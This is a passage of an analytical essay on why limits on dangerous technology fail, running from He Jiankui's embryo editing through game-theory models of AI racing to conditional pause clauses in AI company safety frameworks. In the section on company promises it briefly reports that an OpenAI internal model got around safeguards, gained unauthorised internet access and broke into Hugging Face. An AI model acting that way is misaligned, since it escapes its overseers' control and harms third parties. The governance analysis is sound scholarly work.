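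### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In biology, one researcher broke a limit that most of his field upheld. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool from 2012, is cheap and easy to use, so many laboratories could have tried to edit a human embryo and bring it to birth. Children born this way can pass the changes on to their descendants. An international summit in 2015 declared it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of such editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed, as *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* recounts.

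He Jiankui (He is the family name), a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began his project the following year. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. According to Marchione's *First gene-edited babies claimed in China* (2018), the aim was to protect the children from catching HIV later in life. The fathers were already unlikely to infect them, because washing the sperm removes the virus.

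He Jiankui seems to have believed he was doing good. He told Marchione the work would help the families, and that if it harmed a child he would feel their pain and bear the responsibility. His application for ethical approval compared the project to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had earned a Nobel Prize. Official investigators said he wanted personal fame and gain. Both accounts could be true, since a researcher who expects fame may find it easier to believe a procedure is safe.

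Anyone who relied on He Jiankui's public statements would have thought he was cautious. At a meeting in California in January 2017, he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". That July, with his trial already running, he told a conference in New York that the field should go slowly, because a single failure might kill it. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for the journal Science, describes both talks.

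He also concealed much from the people involved. The consent forms called the project "AIDS vaccine development", and he did not add it to China's clinical trial register until November 2018, after the first births. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so healthy people took the blood tests in the volunteers' place. A court later found that he had forged ethics review documents and that doctors had implanted embryos without knowing they were edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

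Some of this is still unclear. The hospital that supposedly approved the trial said its ethics committee had never met about it and someone had probably forged the signatures. But the committee's head had told the Associated Press, "We think this is ethical." Cohen also notes that the 2019 investigators published no proof of their findings.

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew about the project or suspected it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, warned him that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be told more. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour in early 2018 telling him why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus said in the Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited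 babies experiment?* (2018).

He Jiankui learned what several better-qualified people thought and went ahead anyway. His critics mostly objected in private. None of them had the authority to stop him, and no international body existed to enforce the rules.

The news broke on 26 November 2018, the day before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, had found the project in the trial register. He Jiankui had planned to wait for a journal article, but now allowed the Associated Press to report that twin girls had been born. Two days later he told the summit that another woman was pregnant.

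His own data showed that one twin had only one altered copy of the gene and could still catch HIV. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing expert, said this child had almost nothing to gain and faced unknown risks.

More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and the university dismissed him. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* records that in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. Before the sentencing, he had written to a Stanford ethicist that he had "pushed too quickly" without open discussion. He was out of prison by April 2022.

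Scientists still disagree about whether a clearer rule would have stopped He Jiankui. A 2017 report from the US National Academies said that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it acknowledged were vague. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, thinks scientific leaders contributed to the affair by failing to set a clear limit. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who worked on the report, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have changed He Jiankui's mind.

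She may be right about him, but when she asked whether he understood the report's principles, he answered that he had complied with all the criteria. A limit that lasts until some condition is met is weak if the party that wants to proceed decides whether it has been met. An agreement to pause AI "until it is safe" would have the same flaw unless someone else decided what counted as safe.

The prison sentence did not end interest in embryo editing. Fortune (2025) reported that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to work on it. Piquard (2026) points out in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* that the technique is still largely banned, though Preventive's founder presents the idea as valuable only if it proves safe.

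### Voting, deference and the principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity for actors who care about the common good. Under this principle, an actor that could take a step alone should make itself less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. It need not change its mind about the step, an approach they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought".

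There are several ways to follow the principle. With five actors and the same independent errors as before, they give these results:

| Rule | Harmful step (value −1) goes ahead | Good step (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each requires an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote decides | 3% | 97% |
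| All share their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 99% |
| Every actor must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

Sharing estimates of the danger works best, but competitors have reasons to misreport theirs, and spreading the evidence may itself be dangerous. Setting a higher threshold for acting requires no communication, though each actor must know roughly how many others could take the step. When the actors cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects a majority to approve.

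A real vote does nearly as well as sharing everything, as long as the voters' errors are independent. If half of the variance in those errors is shared, the harmful step passes 11 percent of the time instead of 3, because the evidence that misleads one voter often misleads the rest.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. Bostrom and his co-authors observe that some people never acquire the means to take a step because they judge it to be harmful. A vote among those who did acquire the means will therefore lean towards going ahead. This seems a serious problem for AI, because people who thought the technology too dangerous to build had little reason to found a company to build it. Everyone the step would affect also has a claim to vote, though the group might fairly exclude an actor that intends to ignore the result.

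Deferring to a common decision has worked before. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But the microbiologists had to wait only about eight months, and they probably had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

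Deferring to national law is simpler, but it can let a single country break the limit, rather than a single laboratory. The country that views the step most favourably will allow it, and people who want to take it can go there. He Jiankui considered basing a gene-editing business in Thailand because the rules might be less strict. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who discussed opening a clinic with him, had already gone to Mexico to perform an IVF procedure that the United States did not allow.

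A more basic weakness of the principle is that it appeals only to actors who want to do what is best for everyone, so a developer that cares mainly about winning has no reason to adopt it. And if powerful actors learn to defer to each other, they may do so for harmful ends. The 2013 paper gives the example of a crime cartel, which society would prefer to see break up. People who suspect that AI companies want to shape the rules in their own favour have a milder version of this worry.

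### When acting alone does good

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the two-team race model, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks society already copes with it in many areas. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), he imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless.

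In his view, the curse matters most where these protections are missing, for example with very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would fit all three descriptions. This still describes frontier AI fairly well, since no treaty yet limits its development.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more sweeping objection. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a principle in favour of conformity would slow progress further. Its examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The history of IVF gives this argument some support. Critics denounced Robert Edwards when he announced the first IVF baby in 1978, and the technique has since helped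 millions of people to have children.

Bostrom and his co-authors concede that obeying their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good. They suggest that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, or that in the past the curse helped to offset excessive respect for authority. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. If most of those lone actors were in effect betting on science, their successes amount to one large bet that paid off, and are weaker evidence about the next bet.

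Commenters on the forum post questioned whether its examples illustrate the curse. Galileo and the Catholic Church, for example, did not share a view of the common good, so their conflict was not a case of one side making an honest mistake about it. Another commenter pointed out that inventors used to affect mainly when a technology arrived, whereas some could now determine humanity's future permanently.

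The most important difference between IVF and AI is whether others could repair a mistake. If early IVF had gone badly, some families would have suffered terribly, but doctors could have stopped. A developer that wrongly dismissed the danger of a very powerful AI system might give nobody that chance. According to the forum post, some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but people there already understand the harm well. In AI, people disagree about the harm itself, which is when the curse applies.

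Some useful steps in AI also need nobody's consent. Rendall and colleagues point out that if one state found and shared a way to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, other states would probably adopt it. A limit on development therefore should not discourage developers from publishing safety methods on their own, unless those methods would also help rivals build more powerful systems.

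### When one actor can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse. If a step needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic actor decides whether it happens, so good steps are taken too rarely. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution, and a single state can hold up a treaty that every signatory must ratify.

A joint limit on AI is a step of this kind. Suppose the limit is worth +1 to the world and five parties must all agree to it. With the same errors as before, each party has an 84 percent chance of recognising that the limit is good, but the chance that all five do is only 42 percent. That chance is 71 percent with two parties and 3 percent with twenty. This is a good reason to begin with the few parties whose participation is essential and let the rest join later.

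Under the principle of conformity, a government that doubts the danger but sees that most of the others favour a limit should be more willing to sign than it would be based on its own estimate alone. An actor that thinks AI is safe may find this hard to accept, because it would be giving up benefits it considers real to prevent a disaster it does not expect. The others may have to offer it something in return, such as a share of the technology.

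## How doubt about others' compliance unravels a limit

In the unilateralist's curse, a limit fails because one actor underrates the danger. A limit can also fail among developers who all judge the danger correctly, if each expects another to cheat. Better evidence about AI will not help them, because they already accept that it is dangerous. Whether the limit holds depends on how far they trust one another and on what each would do if it were certain that all the others had stopped.

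### Two games that are easy to confuse

Suppose that each party to a limit can either restrain its AI development or race. These payoffs describe two different situations:

| What happens | Assurance problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone restrains | 4 | 4 |
| A party races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone races | 2 | 2 |
| A party restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the others do. It gets 5 instead of 4 if they hold back, and 2 instead of 0 if they race. Everyone therefore races and gets 2, although all of them would prefer the 4 they would get if everyone held back. Trust makes no difference, because a party that is sure the others will hold back still gains by racing.

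In the assurance problem, a party does best by restraining if it expects the others to restrain, since 4 is better than 3, and by racing if it expects them to race. Universal restraint and universal racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the parties believe about one another. Game theorists also call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

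Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains its headline by saying that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in each. The games differ in whether a company would keep racing after all its rivals had stopped.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers describe an assurance problem, but they are weak evidence of one, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to stop.

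*The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both argue that states face a trust dilemma, because even the winner of a race would face serious dangers. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 4 to a state, and that winning alone is worth 10 if the winner keeps control of its AI and −20 if it does not. With a 25 percent chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 2.5, which is less than joint restraint. With a 5 percent chance, it is worth 8.5. Racing alone becomes the better outcome when the chance falls below 20 percent, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that doubts the danger may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while its more worried rival is in a trust dilemma.

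*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI development as a choice between restraint and advance for many actors. It cautions that developers, deployers and states may not all face the same payoffs.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each either pause or race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be severe enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the harm seems low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may face an assurance problem, in which each would pause if it were sure the other would too, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. More trust would not solve that last case, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped.

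### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance problem, let p be the probability that all the other parties comply. Restraint is worth 4p on average, because it pays nothing if anyone cheats. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when

4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3

A party that thinks the chance of full compliance is 60 percent should therefore race, even though it wants and expects the limit to work.

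Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discuss such minimum levels of trust in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). These levels depend largely on the payoffs, so an agreement can increase trust or reduce the amount it needs. If a party could resume work quickly after discovering that the other had cheated, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. If racing alone became more attractive, with a payoff of 3.5, the threshold would rise to 80 percent.

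The two-thirds threshold applies to the probability that all the other parties comply. If there are five others and they decide independently, each must be at least about 92 percent likely to comply, because 0.92⁵ is roughly two thirds. With 20 others, each must be 98 percent likely to comply. The requirement is lower if the parties' decisions are linked, for instance because two governments control all the companies. If the others would either all comply or all cheat, a two-thirds chance that they comply is enough.

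### How one insecure party drives out the rest

If each of six parties believes that every other party is 95 percent likely to comply, then each is 77 percent confident that all five others will, which is above the two-thirds threshold.

Party A, however, would suffer especially badly if it fell behind. It values restraining alone at −2, so it needs 80 percent confidence and prepares to race. The others learn of its position and lower their trust in it from 95 to 80 percent. This leaves party B with 65 percent confidence, just below the 67 percent that it needs. The other parties then come to doubt B as well:

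| Party | Confidence it needs | Confidence it has when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 77% |
| B | 67% | 65% |
| C | 60% | 55% |
| D | 50% | 46% |
| E | 40% | 39% |
| F | 35% | 33% |

Five of the six members were confident enough to stay at first, but the agreement collapsed before anyone had cheated. A false rumour that A was preparing to race would have had the same effect. A small reassurance could have prevented the collapse. If A had been 96 percent sure of each of the others instead of 95, its overall confidence would have been 82 percent and it would have stayed. It may therefore be worth giving the most anxious member extra access or guarantees.

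People seem to react to one another in this way. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, a rival's unsafe move was the best predictor of a participant's next one. The researchers also simulated a population of players who copied successful strategies. When the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent, players who were always unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the most successful players opened with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival. Opening safely and then responding was best only at 90 percent. These simulations assumed that success strongly influenced what players copied. The version that best matched the human choices was much more random, so these results only loosely support this account of how people behaved.

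### When a firm cannot tell that its rival has stopped

The payoff table assumes that everyone chooses once. In reality, a developer can watch its rivals for a while and stop later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this situation when news of a rival's decision arrives late.

Two identical firms each improve a technology at a constant speed until they decide to stop, which is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may strike at a rate that both know, permanently ending both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built.

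If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always has a limit, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the gain from advancing alone. At that point a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will notice and do the same. But this is later than the two would choose together. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, firms acting jointly would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.25, their net gain from advancing together. In the paper's exponential example, competing firms continue until the disaster rate reaches 0.5.

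Stopping is riskier when a rival learns of it only after a delay. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and prolongs the danger. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop still exist.

For a technology whose danger is already too great to justify advancing alone, the longest average delay that rules out an endless race is

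(λ − α + β) / (rα)

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the disaster rate (λ) is 1, the gain from a firm's own progress (α) is 0.5, the loss from its rival's progress (β) is 0.25, and the rate at which firms discount future profits (r) is 0.1. If both firms stop at once, each gets 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 times that profit, and a firm that stops without its rival ever noticing gets 0.74 times. This is an assurance problem, and the longest tolerable delay is 15 years.

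That requirement is lenient because a year of racing in this example carries a 63 percent chance of disaster, so firms have little to lose by stopping. They would need to learn of defections sooner if the technology were less dangerous, the gains from racing were larger or the firms were less patient.

When news arrives faster than this threshold, neither firm races forever, but each still wants the other to stop first. They may race past the point where they would have stopped with perfect observation. When monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

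### Trust can matter more than fast news

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. They call such a rival irrational, but a firm that sincerely thought the technology was safe could behave in the same way. With their illustrative numbers and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability that each firm assigns to its rival being rational:

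- Below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever.
- Above about 17 percent, a firm can gain by stopping first. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are far below two thirds because racing forever is worth only about an eighth as much as stopping together. Firms that are afraid enough of disaster can cooperate even if they trust each other very little. Cooperation is harder in AI because firms do not all share this fear.

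Faster news can also do harm. Suppose two firms each give the other an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news of each other's actions takes three years on average, they can both stop at once. If it takes one year, they race in every equilibrium, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, stopping first can be worthwhile, and cooperation becomes possible again. In this example, faster news does harm only when each firm gives the other between about a 7 and 12 percent chance of being rational, so it is a poor reason to oppose monitoring in general. But it shows why agreeing on a date to stop can help, since no party then has to go first.

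This model fits a permanent halt better than a temporary pause because firms in it can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that if firms could resume, the limit on how far they race would no longer hold, although the threat of resuming might persuade them to stop earlier.

### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months later by the same two economists, lets firms change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen, and its rate can rise as capability gets further ahead. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause does not end the danger until safety knowledge has caught up.

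Firms that "pace" advance together at speed g and run no risk. Their profits still grow, though more slowly than if they raced. Using α and β as before, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, there are three cases for firms that start level with each other and with safety knowledge:

| Disaster rate when capability exceeds safety | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium |
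| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the rival is not |

The lower boundary, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the disaster rate is below this, both firms do better by racing and have nothing to gain from an agreement, even if the public would benefit. The upper boundary, (1 − g)α, is the extra growth one firm gets by racing when its rival will race anyway.

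In the middle case, the firms again face an assurance problem. With a discount rate of 3 and a danger equivalent to a constant disaster rate of 0.9, joint pacing gives each firm 0.400 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 for joint racing. In the paper's example, a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing throughout.

In the pacing equilibrium, cooperation also requires the leader to slow or pause while the follower races to catch up. This would answer Goldstein and Salib's worry about a deal that leaves China permanently second, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept it. If the leader is already too far beyond what safety research can handle, it prefers to keep racing to preserve its lead despite the danger, so waiting too long can make cooperation impossible.

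Faster safety research reduces the danger at any given level of capability. It also narrows the gap between the racing speed and the safe speed, so firms gain less from racing. If g rose to 0.75, the two boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant disaster rate of 0.9 would then be high enough to rule out the equilibrium in which both firms race regardless.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

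*Cooperating against Catastrophe* then assumes that a firm's internal model becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag, L. Profits and danger also come only from deployed models. Both firms start by pacing, and each plans to race forever if it discovers that the other has sped up. But a firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, and the rival can never close that gap.

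If the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability exceeds safety, cheating gives a firm

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers profits while the rival is unaware, and the second covers profits after both have started racing. Pacing gives 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.400 with these numbers. At a disaster rate of 0.9, cheating gives about 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of time, so the firms can cooperate. If the lag is 1, cheating gives 0.410 and pacing breaks down.

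The longest lag that still permits pacing rises with the danger:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

When the disaster rate is below 0.5, no lag is short enough to make pacing possible, while at 1 or above pacing is possible with any lag. The model's unit of time is unspecified and could be a month or a decade, so an inspector cannot use these figures to decide how quickly to work. The tolerable lag depends heavily on the disaster rate, becoming about seven times as long when the rate rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9.

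Cooperation therefore survives if the danger is serious enough and rivals discover cheating soon enough to respond. The paper suggests that evaluators such as METR could help by tracking internal models before deployment. But it remains an equilibrium for everyone to race, no matter how quickly cheating is detected, so even excellent monitoring would only make a limit possible. The parties would still have to agree to start pacing and believe that the others would too.

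Both papers assume that the two firms know the disaster rate and agree on it. If one firm thought the rate was below 0.5 and the other thought it was 0.9, prompt and honest reports would not be enough to keep the first firm to the limit.

### The argument that pausing is never rational

The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a pause is "a robustly dominated strategy" that no rational actor who wants to survive can choose, however dangerous they think superintelligence is. The argument depends on the race having a final round, cheating going undetected, and the winner taking an enormous prize.

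A final round matters because people often cooperate to protect future cooperation. If everyone knows which round is the last, they have no future cooperation left to protect and will cheat in that round. Expecting this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. According to the post, superintelligence would create such a final round by giving its first owner a lead that others could never close.

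It also incorrectly states that cooperation requires some chance of the game continuing forever. Suppose parties play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly and all race permanently after any breach. They can sustain restraint if the chance of another round is always at least one third, even if the game is certain to end eventually. The size of the prize is a better argument against lasting restraint, because if racing alone paid 50 instead of 5, that chance would have to be about 96 percent. In an assurance problem, though, the parties can cooperate even in a known final round, because restraint is the best response to restraint.

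The post argues that a secret attempt at superintelligence would look like ordinary or safety research until it succeeded. If a cheat could win outright before anyone noticed, the threats that sustain pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would be useless. A commenter replies that countries could avoid building the most advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are easier to check. The post's author answers that the danger comes from capability, which new methods might achieve with less compute. This is a serious problem for a limit on compute. It may get worse as compute grows, since a secret advance would then take less time and leave a shorter window to respond, as Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Still, the post's argument depends on detection being impossible, and this problem shows only that it is difficult and uncertain.

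The remaining step uses minimax regret, a rule by which an actor works out the most it could regret each choice, then takes the choice with the smaller maximum. Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 100, a continued pause 10, subordination to a rival 0, and being caught cheating −20. An actor that pauses while its rival wins gets 0 when it might have had 100, so its regret could be 100. An actor that cheats and is caught by a pausing rival gets −20 instead of 10, a regret of only 30. Because 30 is less than 100, an actor following the rule races.

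If the rival complies and would catch a cheat, pausing is better than racing by 30, so pausing is not dominated, meaning worse whatever happens. The rule also leaves out probabilities, so following it would mean racing even if the rival had only a one-in-a-million chance of cheating successfully.

More importantly, the example ignores the possibility that the winner loses control of its AI. If that outcome is worth −200, the worst regret from racing rises to 210 and the same rule recommends pausing. The author concedes in the comments that the argument assumes a positive prize, and that the prize becomes a gamble if the winner might face devastation. The prize might also be smaller than the argument requires. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a pause stable when the loser keeps some of the benefits.

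Despite these objections, the post raises one valid worry, which is that a failed pause could leave the most reckless developers in front. The developers most likely to cheat during a pause are probably those who care least about safety.

### Could a few people settle it?

Grace thinks the problem may be much easier. In her April essay, she questions whether a mutual pause would fail to happen if Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei decided on one together. She suspects they could win over the other people they needed and work out verification and policing. China's leader would also have to take part, and she questions whether he is beyond reason or incentives, and whether the four really have nothing he wants.

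A small group does require less trust among its members. With the payoffs used earlier, each of these five people would need to be about 90 percent confident that each of the others would comply, if they acted independently. If two governments could bind every developer in their countries, each would need only 67 percent confidence in the other. A meeting could also link the participants' decisions, since each would know that the others were waiting for the same assurance.

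Promises made at such a meeting would prove little by themselves. A party that intends to race still has reason to promise restraint, because it gets 3 if the others hold back and only 2 if they race too. The others need evidence that a party planning to cheat would be unwilling to provide, such as access for inspectors. The company heads also depend on investors and boards that may not share their fears, and they cannot speak for developers who are not at the meeting.

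Events since April partly support Grace. The endorsements of Amodei's September essay suggest that willingness was more common than many people had assumed. But China has not agreed to a pause, and the verification details that Grace expected capable people to work out are still unsettled.

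## Company promises to slow down that depend on competitors

A company in an assurance problem wants to promise that it will stop if its rivals do. Some leading developers have put versions of this promise in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on handling dangerous models. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. But they contain some of the most specific promises to stop that frontier developers have made, so it matters what happens to those promises when one developer is careless.

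### The parts of a promise

Like a joint pause, a company's promise to slow down needs a trigger, an action, a judge and a condition for resuming work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

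| Promise | Trigger | Action | Judge | Work resumes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" threshold | A model reaches it | No deployment | OpenAI's leaders | The risks are low enough |
| Anthropic's original pledge (2023) | Models outgrow the required safeguards | Pause training of stronger models | Anthropic | The safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic's waiting period (2026) | A model that advances the frontier finishes training | Keep it out of work to improve later models | Anthropic | 14 days have passed |

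Each company judges for itself whether the conditions of its promise have been met, and it can fail to notice when they have. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Pachocki's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to continue, whereas at present a company stops only after a bad result. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

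### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

In September 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original explanation that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. The pledge was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

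Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not change his mind later, so the phrase is a candid description of what the company gave up.

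In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. In July it narrowed the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate was constant or slowing. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

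The company has since acted more cautiously than its policy requires. It postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not going well enough. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), no incident prompted the delay, and the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

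Both companies therefore slowed down without waiting for a joint agreement, which counts against the view that competition makes it impossible to slow down alone. But a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and rivals cannot rely on restraint that a company may drop at any time.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework allows the company to loosen its own rules if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the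 framework.

In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's clauses work the other way round, because what competitors do can create obligations for it. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or that double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic makes these commitments:

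- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
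- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to. It has told investors that it may soon cross the threshold for doubled progress, but it would not then have to stop unless it also had a clear lead or evidence that all its rivals were being careful.

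Missing or false information about competitors can release a company from a promise to slow down, just as a careless rival can. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which situation applies. A competitor that exaggerates its progress could therefore remove the "clear evidence" that Anthropic has a lead, and one that keeps its safeguards secret could prevent Anthropic from having strong evidence about all its competitors, even if no company has done anything dangerous.

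### How one careless developer lowers the standard

Safeguards cost money, and a company that skips them gains an advantage. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute a training run needs. A rival that skipped it could do about 20 percent more training with the same chips.

Suppose a rival releases a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Five careful companies could each save money by dropping their safeguards, but each one that did would add an independent 1 percent risk. Each can truthfully say that its own decision raises the total risk only from 10 to 10.9 percent, but if all five drop their safeguards, the total is 14.4 percent.

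OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if the company considered how others would respond to its decision. Its promise to stay more protective than the careless developer does not set a minimum, because if that developer lowered its safeguards again, OpenAI could lower its own and still be more protective. Under Anthropic's clauses, a single competitor that cannot make a strong case for its safety releases the company from its duty to match the others.

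The companies have a serious reason for these clauses. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Pausing alone would indeed gain little more time than the leader's head start. But Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its pledge in anticipation of the problem.

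Conditional promises are also a poor way to get companies to start holding back. If two companies each promise to be as careful as the other, both can keep their promises without being careful.

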